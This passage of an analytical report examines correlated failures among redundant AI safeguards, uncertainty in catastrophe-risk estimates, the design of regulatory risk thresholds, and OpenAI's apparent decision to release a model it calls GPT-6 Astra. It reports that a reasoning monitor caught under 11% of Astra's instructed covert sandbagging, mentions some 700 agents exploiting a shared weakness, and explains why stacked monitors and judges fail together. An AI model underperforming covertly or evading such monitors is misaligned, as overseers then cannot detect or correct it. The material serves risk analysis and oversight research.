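Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems from programming contests and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. Of the remaining programs, 88% were fully correct. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs,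 such as the largest permitted values, where redundancy is most needed.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. A company could therefore test two filters, see them fail on different attacks, and wrongly conclude that they share no weakness.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

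The agent's safeguards judge actions rather than write programs, so evidence on how models answer questions may be more relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on another set of about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

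Models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than chance, on average, after this adjustment. However, a risk model mainly needs the rate at which two safeguards are both wrong, which agreement between wrong answers doesn't directly measure.

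*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated language models' errors are when they judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs of responses and were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

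If two safeguards each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then when one fails, the other also fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.56, that probability is 56%, so adding the second safeguard reduces failures by less than half. If the failures were independent, it would reduce them a hundredfold. Nobody has shown that the judges' correlation applies to other tasks or to much rarer failures, so this example illustrates the risk but doesn't estimate its size.

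Some of the judges' apparent agreement may also come from errors in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4% of pairs. The judges will then seem to be wrong on about 8% of pairs, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong reference answers affect their correlation much less.

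### Do errors converge as models improve?

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. When both models were wrong on one of the 14,000 questions, pairs that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Its measure removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

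Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because weaker models shared simple faults that stronger ones avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. The study did not test the most advanced models. The evidence therefore supports convergence for answering questions and judging responses, but not as a general rule.

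If models' errors become more alike as the models improve, redundant safeguards will be less useful than their individual accuracy suggests. When shared failures dominate, the probability that all the safeguards fail together is roughly βp, where p is each safeguard's failure rate and β is the share of those failures common to all of them. If a new generation of models halves p but doubles β, that probability stays the same.

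### Does using different providers help?

Language models from different companies are trained largely on the same public internet, so they can make the same factual errors and miss the same things. Many companies also adapt the same trained model, called a base model, for their own products, and they may not disclose this. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement connects the two models. A developer who buys safeguards from two suppliers could therefore get nearly the same safeguard from both.

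Identical copies of a model share all their weaknesses. Random variation in their responses may make one copy fail where another succeeds, but the same inputs are hard for all of them. Many copies can also act on a weakness at the same time, as around 700 agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

Copying a system doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can concentrate them. If 100 companies each run a system that fails once in 10,000 years on average, independent failures will occur one at a time, about once a century. If the systems are copies that all fail in response to the same event, 100 failures will occur together about once in 10,000 years. The top-level frequency for each system is the same in both cases, but society faces a much larger accident in the second.

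How much diversity helps depends on the task:

| Source | Measure | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the gain from independence that three voting programs achieve | 27% (same model) | 44% (different models) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation between leading judges' errors | 0.40 (same provider) | 0.42 (different providers) |
| Tieman and Markou | Shared wrong answers in excess of chance, on a scale where 1 is the maximum | 0.167 (most similar outputs) | 0.086 (least similar outputs) |

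Using different models clearly helps with programs, but more than half of the potential gain is still lost. Among the leading judges, changing the provider made no difference. Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models were by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. This may be a better guide to shared errors than company names, though even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

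Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading judges and weaker open-weight ones. Combining the two is less useful than this figure suggests. The average accuracies and correlations imply that when a leading judge is wrong, another leading judge is also wrong about 48% of the time, and a weaker one about 43% of the time. The weaker judge is only slightly better at catching the error, and it is wrong on a third of all pairs. A vote among six leading and five weaker judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

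A different kind of safeguard may help more than a different model. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that two methods can fail together less often than independent methods would if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, which makes the covariance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula negative. For example, a clever argument can't change a fixed rule that blocks every payment above $1,000, although the rule doesn't stop harmful actions that involve no payment. Ghanem argues that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the types of fault they cover, but he hasn't yet tested this across a whole system.

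Even very different safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider reviewers who vote on whether an AI agent may make a change. They count the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve it. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of the five read the same outdated data, that number is one. Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can't increase it. An agent's filter and its human reviewer can also fail together if both read a summary that the agent wrote. A reviewer who sees the filter's verdict before forming an opinion is not independent of the filter either.

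A company can test for dependence by passing one safeguard's failures to the next. If the model fails to refuse 1% of harmful attempts, 30,000 simulated attempts will produce about 300 failures, and the company can run the filter on these. Ghanem proposes comparing the result with the filter's failure rate on cases chosen independently of the model. If the filter misses 20% of the model's failures but only 1% of other harmful actions, the model and filter fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, so the event tree should use the 20% figure.

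### When the estimates are wrong together

Uncertainty about a shared failure probability creates another kind of dependence. Suppose three safeguards fail independently and have the same failure probability, but the company is unsure what it is. It gives a 90% chance to 0.001 and a 10% chance to 0.1. The mean is 0.0109, and cubing it gives about 1.3 in a million for all three failing. But if the true value is 0.1, all three fail once in 1,000 times, so the correct mean is about 10% of 0.001, or 100 in a million. The first estimate is 77 times too low because it leaves out that if one safeguard is worse than expected, all three are.

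With a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 10, the difference is even larger. The mean of p³ is e^(3σ²) times the cube of the mean of p, where σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40, so the ratio is about 350. This formula is exact for a lognormal distribution, but the distribution gives some weight to impossible probabilities above 1. That hardly matters if the median is 0.0001. If the median is 0.01, counting every value above 1 as 1 reduces the ratio to about 94.

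The mathematics resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, except that it averages over the failure probabilities the analyst considers possible instead of over inputs. The remedy differs because this kind of dependence disappears once testing reveals the true failure probability, whereas a fire that disables three pumps will still disable them however well the analyst understands it.

Risk models of AI misuse can contain this error when they treat an AI's abilities at successive stages of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an AI gives attackers either a 10% or a 50% chance of success at each, depending on how capable it turns out to be. If both are equally likely, the average chance per stage is 30%, and multiplying across the four stages gives a 0.8% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But an AI that is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks will probably also be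 good at spreading through them. If it has the same level of ability at every stage, the attack's average chance of success is 3.1%, almost four times as high.

SaferAI's simulations avoid part of the problem by keeping each expert's answers together, but they still sample each factor separately from that expert's distributions. They therefore treat an expert's uncertainty about how capable the AI will be as if it were unrelated from one factor to the next. Jackson and colleagues note the same weakness in some cybersecurity risk models, which often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

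Asking several language models for the inputs doesn't guarantee independent estimates either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation can arise without a shared flaw, since two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever happens. These models are also old, but an analyst who treats three such estimates as independent will still be too confident in their average.

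### Adding dependence to the model

Analysts can represent dependence between inputs with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. In a common version, the computer draws a set of correlated normal variables, finds the percentile of each, and gives each input the value at that percentile of its own distribution. If the correlations are positive, the inputs tend to be high together.

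The result is sensitive to the correlation. For three lognormal inputs with an error factor of 10, the mean of their product rises above the independent figure as follows:

| Correlation between the inputs' logarithms | Mean of the product, compared with independence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times |
| 0.3 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times |
| 0.7 | 61 times |
| 1 | About 350 times |

An expert might find it hard to say whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.7, but the choice changes the answer tenfold. Each pair of inputs also needs its own correlation, so for the ten factors in the small-business ransomware scenario, analysts would have to estimate 45 correlations in addition to the ten distributions. Even then, under a normal copula, the more extreme the values, the less likely the inputs are to reach them together. If the worst case is an AI that suddenly becomes much better at everything, the analyst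 needs another type of copula with still more parameters.

A Bayesian network can represent the reason for the correlation. In the four-stage attack, the analyst would add a variable for the AI's general ability, with arrows to all four stages. Test results for one stage would then change the estimates for the others. For ten stages that each succeed or fail, a model that assumes independence needs ten probabilities. Adding one shared variable with two levels raises the number to 21, while allowing every possible form of dependence raises it to 1,023. The shared-variable model is manageable, but it assumes that the stages are independent once the AI's ability is known.

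An easier first step is to run the simulation twice, once with a separate draw for every uncertain input and once with the same percentile for all of them. For the four-stage attack, the two runs give 0.8% and 3.1%. If a company would make the same decision at both figures, it doesn't need to know the correlation between stages. For three safeguards with an error factor of 10, the two runs could differ by a factor of 350, and the company would need to find out how strongly the errors in its estimates are correlated.

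## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit

Suppose a company estimates that its AI system will cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 years, which is a fifth of the regulator's limit of once in 20,000 years, or 0.00005 per year. The estimate is the median of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, so the mean is about 0.000027 per year, roughly half the limit, and the 95th percentile is 0.0001, twice the limit. The company may deploy the system if the regulator compares the mean with the limit, but not if it uses the 95th percentile.

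### Mean or percentile

The main argument for the mean is that, for an event this rare, it almost exactly equals the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year. A company that knows its frequency is 0.000027 faces the same chance as one with the wide distribution above. The mean also accounts for uncertainty. If the median stayed the same but the error factor were 30, the mean would be 0.000085 and the system would fail to meet the limit. Siu and colleagues add that the mean is easy to calculate and compare with a limit, although it has no everyday meaning. In the distribution above, it is at the 76th percentile, higher than both the median and the most likely value.

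The NRC's staff considered testing both the mean and the 90th percentile when they wrote Regulatory Guide 1.174, but settled on the mean alone. In this example, a regulator who borrowed one of the guide's limits and applied it to the 95th percentile would make the limit almost four times stricter.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to report that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%. This describes the situation a company is probably in, but the overall chance of a catastrophe also includes the cases in which the risk turns out to be much higher.

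The argument for using a percentile is that the mean doesn't show how likely the system is to exceed the limit, which here is 12%. If a regulator approves many systems based on the mean and the errors in the estimates are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates will roughly cancel out. But if all the analysts use the same flawed method, every estimate may be too low, and a catastrophe can't be undone once the regulator discovers the flaw.

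The choice is between approving dangerous systems and rejecting safe ones. Suppose analysts' medians vary around the true frequency with an error factor of 10, and they report this uncertainty correctly. These are the chances that a system passes:

| True frequency per year | Passes on the mean | Passes on the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (twice the limit) | 12% | 2% |
| 0.00005 (at the limit) | 24% | 5% |
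| 0.000005 (a tenth of the limit) | 83% | 50% |
| 0.000001 (a fiftieth of the limit) | 98% | 87% |

The percentile test stops nearly all systems whose risk is twice the limit, but it also stops half of those whose risk is a tenth of the limit.

A percentile test has two weaknesses of its own. First, the result doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of possibilities are. If there is a 96% chance that the frequency is one in a million and a 4% chance that it is one in 100, the 95th percentile is one in a million and the system passes, although the mean is eight times the limit. Second, a company can pass by being overconfident. With the original median, a company that claimed an error factor of 4 instead of 10 would report a 95th percentile of 0.00004 and pass. A regulator could guard against the first weakness by testing the mean as well, but both tests are reliable only if the company doesn't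 understate its error factor.

Whichever test the regulator chooses, the analyst should use realistic inputs and leave it to the regulator to apply caution when making the decision. Siu and colleagues quote a 1991 warning from the NRC's outside advisers that conservative assumptions in the analysis followed by a conservative decision can lead to self-deception or wasted resources. If the analyst triples every input to be safe and the regulator then applies a strict percentile, the regulator won't know how large the safety margin is.

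### When scenarios are missing

Neither test is enough if the risk model omits important scenarios, because even the 95th percentile is then an upper estimate only of the risk from the scenarios the model includes.

An estimate that covers only part of the risk can show that a system fails a limit, but not that it passes. If the mean for the listed scenarios is 0.00006 per year, the system exceeds the limit of 0.00005 whatever the analyst has missed. If the mean is 0.000027, the system passes only if all the unlisted scenarios together add less than 0.000023, or about one catastrophe in 43,000 years. The company needs evidence for this upper bound, which an operating record could provide only after about 130,000 years without a catastrophe.

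A more practical approach is to estimate how often anything harmful gets past a final barrier, whatever the cause. If an AI agent can reach the outside world only through one gateway, the company can test the gateway without listing every reason the agent might misuse it. The company must also show that there is no way around the gateway. This is another claim about completeness, but it covers a much smaller system.

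### Choosing a unit of exposure

Suppose 20 deployments each have a frequency of 0.00005 per year, so all of them just meet the limit. Together they cause 20 × 0.00005 = 0.001 catastrophes per year, or one in 1,000 years. This sum is correct even if their failures aren't independent. Suppose also that the deployments run on two models and serve 100 million people. The same danger can then be stated in four ways:

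| Unit | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| All systems together | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each model | 1 in 2,000 |
| Each deployment | 1 in 20,000 |
| Each user | 1 in 100 billion |

A limit per user lets the total risk grow with the number of users. This may be reasonable for bad medical advice, since most of the harm falls on people who chose to use the system, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe that could kill anyone, whether or not they use it. A limit per deployment lets the total grow with the number of products. A limit per model covers all the products that share a flaw, but it still allows more risk whenever a company releases another model.

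Reactor limits have the same gap. Siu and colleagues estimate that American reactors together have about a 0.5% chance of a core damage accident each year, or 5% over ten years, although the average reactor would have only one such accident in 20,000 years. Building more reactors would raise the combined chance of an accident even if no reactor exceeded its own limit.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies collectively. Only a limit on the total restricts that risk directly, but under such a limit, whether one company may deploy depends on what the others have already done. If the total limit were one catastrophe in 10,000 years, 20 equally risky deployments would each be allowed one in 200,000 years, and a 21st could be added only if companies reduced the risk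 from the first 20.

### Passing by redefinition

If the limit applies to each product, a company can meet it by splitting a product into several. Suppose an AI assistant has a frequency of 0.00016 per year, more than three times the limit. The company relaunches it as four separate products for medicine, finance, programming and research, each with a frequency of 0.00004. All four pass, although the model, its users and their questions haven't changed.

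Splitting the harm into categories has the same effect. If a system causes 0.00004 biological catastrophes per year, 0.00003 cyber catastrophes and 0.00001 through loss of control, it fails a limit of 0.00005 on the total but passes if the limit applies to each category. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators avoided this problem for rocket launches. Until 2016, they had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Allowing 100 in a million for each hazard would have more than tripled the permitted risk.

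A company can also narrow the harm by time, place or cause. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would fit companies' planning, but it would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on harm within one country would miss most of the possible victims of a cyberattack. They suggest that a limit might cover harm to users and harm by criminals but leave out job losses caused by AI. Any of these choices may be sensible, but each changes the estimate, so the regulator should define the harm and the unit before setting a numerical limit. It should also count products as one unit if they run on the same model.

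### Total risk and added risk

Criminals already carry out cyberattacks without AI, so a limit on all cyber damage would include harm that a new model didn't cause. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger. The increase should be expressed in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

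When a limit applies to an increase in risk, the difficulty is deciding what to measure the increase from. Suppose the limit is 0.00005 catastrophic cyberattacks per year. There would be 0.0001 per year without AI, current models have raised this to 0.0003, and a new model would raise it to 0.00032. The new model adds 0.00002 to today's risk, which is within the limit. Compared with a world without AI, the increase is 0.00022, which exceeds the limit. If the regulator always compares a new model with the risk just before its release, 20 successive models that each add 0.00004 can all pass and together add 0.0008.

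Competitors make this worse. Suppose either of two companies' new models would raise the frequency of attacks from 0.0001 to 0.0006, and releasing both would raise it no further. If each company assumes the other will release its model anyway, each can claim that its own adds nothing. Both models then pass, and the frequency rises sixfold. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

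An increase in risk is often easier to estimate than the total risk. Siu and colleagues explain that many errors in a reactor's risk model affect the estimated frequencies both before and after a change, so the difference is less sensitive to them. This helps when the change is a new valve, but a more capable AI model may make possible scenarios that the analyst left out, and then the estimated increase is as unreliable as the total.

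### The case for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues' paper makes the main proposal for using risk thresholds in decisions about advanced AI. The paper compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds and compute thresholds, which are set on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the least closely related to harm. Capabilities are more closely related to harm, but whether they lead to it depends on attackers' skills and society's defences.

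The main argument for a risk threshold is that it sets a limit on the harm itself. It also lets a company compare risks from different sources. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other, and limits in deaths or dollars would show the difference. If the company sets the limit in advance, it commits itself to acting on the estimate and can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Companies also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards, rather than being tied to methods that may soon be outdated.

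The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about attackers. Some critics compare AI to electricity and say that its developers cannot foresee every use or be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict which harms count. They think a threshold is most justified where a single event could do great damage and no other company further along the supply chain can be held responsible.

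Setting the limit requires three trade-offs: how much benefit justifies a given harm, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Other industries offer little guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, existing limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The Dutch nuclear limit requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and measured the benefits by companies' revenue. That measure could miss some of AI's benefits, since a model's contribution to science may earn its developer nothing. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit because the public bears much of the risk.

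They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, a regulator limits biological catastrophes caused by a model to 0.00005 per year. Analysts estimate that a model which can explain published research adds 0.000005 per year, and one which can also help a novice correct failed experiments adds 0.0002. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at helping with failed experiments. If a model reaches it, the company can deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk at least fourfold. When the model is ready, the company tests its abilities and doesn't need to estimate the risk again.

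Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold without determining it, because a company may have good reason to doubt the estimate. They also allow companies to use the estimate directly at deployment. If it is above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Using a risk estimate to set a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty in the estimate. If the analysts are wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold will be in the wrong place, and the error will affect every later decision without being visible in it. But the analysts can make the estimate months before a release, when outsiders have time to check it and less money is at stake.

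Since 2024, the demand for estimates has grown faster than the ability to produce them. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds for the time being. A year later, Caputo and colleagues preferred to estimate likelihood and severity wherever possible, to use scenarios where the error ranges are too wide, and to rely on capabilities only where neither works. Jackson and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define these methods, and experts don't agree on what they are.

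### The objection to extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

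A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for technological progress or loss of control. Finally, forecasters can ask people to trust their judgment, but in a 2022 forecasting tournament the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

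A good forecasting record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times more likely than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

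Uncertainty in a risk estimate matters because governments have to justify restrictions to the people they burden. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing a guess as a probability gives it more authority than it deserves, and they recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk from AI were negligible. When they reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

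One reader replied that the uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgment about probabilities when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such criticism by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This principle concerns who must justify a policy, so it doesn't show that the risk is low.

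### Does the objection apply to narrower estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasting depends on what is being estimated and who uses the estimate. They accept forecasts of AI progress and insurers' estimates, and they say that forecasts of extinction may help companies with private decisions.

Yearly damage from cyberattacks is much better suited to estimation. Attacks happen every day, victims and police record some of the losses, and a forecast for next year can be checked the year after. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor cyber damage before major damage, because attackers will exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. If so, analysts will have a chance to correct their estimates before the worst attacks.

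Part of the objection still applies, because nobody has yet checked SaferAI's estimates of cyber damage against real attacks, and such estimates are least reliable for the rarest attacks. A year of data can show whether ordinary ransomware losses have doubled, but not whether an attack that kills 100,000 people has become ten times as likely. If the limit concerns such an attack, the estimate can't be tested, even though it is an estimate of cyber risk.

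People who dismiss extinction estimates may still want analysts to study smaller catastrophes. An essay in Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of debates about the probability of doom but argues for examining the actual ways people could use AI to cause catastrophic harm, and the assumptions and mathematics behind the claims. A PRA does something close to this, whether or not anyone trusts its final figure.

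### Does deploying a system imply a number?

A common reply to sceptics is that every decision to deploy involves some risk, so refusing to estimate it only hides the judgment that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make such judgments implicitly. Suppose a company expects an AI system to produce $1 billion of benefits a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the company weighs benefits against expected losses, deploying makes sense only if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 per year, so a company that deploys the system acts as if the chance is below that level.

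But this doesn't give anyone an estimate. A company could make the same decision if it thought the chance was one in 11,000 or one in a billion, or if it had never thought about the question. Nobody can compare an unstated judgment with a limit of one in 20,000. Asking the company to write down a number may reveal its assumptions, but the number will be no more accurate than the judgment it came from.

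The reply is therefore right that a company can't avoid the risk by declining to estimate it, but this doesn't justify trusting any particular estimate. The break-even probability is more useful than the reply. If all the credible estimates are below one in 100,000, the company in this example can deploy without knowing which is correct. If they range from one in a million to one in 100, the company needs better evidence or a system that would do less damage if it failed.

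### Incentives to estimate low

A limit fixed in advance stops a company from changing its mind about how much risk is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to lower the estimate instead, which it can do without an obvious lie. Suppose a system's true estimate is 0.00015 per year, three times the limit of 0.00005, and was calculated by multiplying four uncertain factors. If the company reduces each factor by 30%, which may be well within the experts' ranges, the estimate falls to 0.000036 and the system passes.

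A company can also obtain several honest estimates and submit the lowest. If five independent teams each produce an estimate with an error factor of 10, the lowest will typically be about a fifth of the true frequency. A system whose true frequency is twice the limit has a 12% chance of passing a single assessment when the mean is compared with the limit. If the company can commission five independent assessments and submit any one of them, the chance rises to about 46%. A regulator therefore needs to see every assessment, including those the company abandoned.

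Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and giving each only one part of the calculation. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that an attacker gets the materials and another the chance that they can release the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would get the system approved. But whoever chooses the stages and combines the answers can still influence the result, so the regulator may have to make its own estimate. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. They think auditors and government rules would reduce it without eliminating it.

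Independent forecasters may have the opposite incentive, to overstate risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who exaggerates a tiny risk is barely penalized. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting it. A regulator who receives a low estimate from a company and a high one from its critics can't assume that the truth is halfway between them.

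After deployment, the regulator can check a company's estimated rates for the more frequent events in the calculation, such as attempts to misuse the model or filter failures. If these estimates were repeatedly too low, the regulator could require a larger margin for the company's next system. This would give companies a reason to estimate honestly, but only for events that happen often enough to be counted.

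## What developers and regulators use to decide on deployment

Leading AI developers measure what a model can do, add safeguards when it reaches a capability threshold, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually express that judgment in words, which the rules in Europe and California allow. No AI developer or regulator seems to decide on deployment by comparing a calculated frequency of harm with a limit.

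### Capability thresholds in company policies

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

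OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to evaluate how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

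Test scores are the numbers that influence OpenAI's decisions. For example, its experts use 322 questions to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The "indicative threshold" is a score of 31%, roughly that of a virologist at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 56%. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four such tests once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology. OpenAI based its newest thresholds for the Critical level partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

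These thresholds compare a model with human specialists or with experts' expectations. Koessler and colleagues wanted developers to derive capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk, but OpenAI doesn't explain its thresholds that way. A score of 31% could correspond to one additional biological attack in a decade or in a million years.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that AI companies share, including plans to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" and required a governance body to approve a safety case before the company deployed a model that had reached one. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. Its 2025 pilot report described the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but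 not completely negligible. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million, so nobody can compare this description with a numerical limit.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. On 18 August, it said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, it used the framework to approve Astra.

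A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no ideas of their own. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

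Irregular, an outside testing company, gave Astra 226 challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI didn't have to reconcile this with its own results, because a capability threshold requires only that a model can do something. To estimate a frequency, OpenAI would have needed to know how often Astra succeeds.

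OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, scanned conversations with automated monitors, restricted suspicious accounts and reserved the most advanced cyber work for vetted users. Another monitor reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task if Astra seems to be acting without authorisation. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then tried to block.

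OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the model two days later. The company expected the safeguards to flag some legitimate work by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). According to the system card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The published explanation gives no frequency of harm and no limit on that frequency. Outsiders can't rule out that the internal report contains some probabilities, because the public summary leaves out details that could help attackers.

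Some of the published evidence counted against release. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. In Astra's favour, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks.

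OpenAI judged the better behaviour more important than the weaker monitoring, noting that it had mostly seen evasion when it instructed the model to evade. That may be right, but OpenAI had no common unit for comparing the two. If a model misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but the monitor missed 50% of cases instead of 5%, undetected misbehaviour would be five times as common. Flags are also an imperfect measure of misbehaviour, because their number falls if the monitor gets worse at detecting it.

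### Where a frequency would have entered

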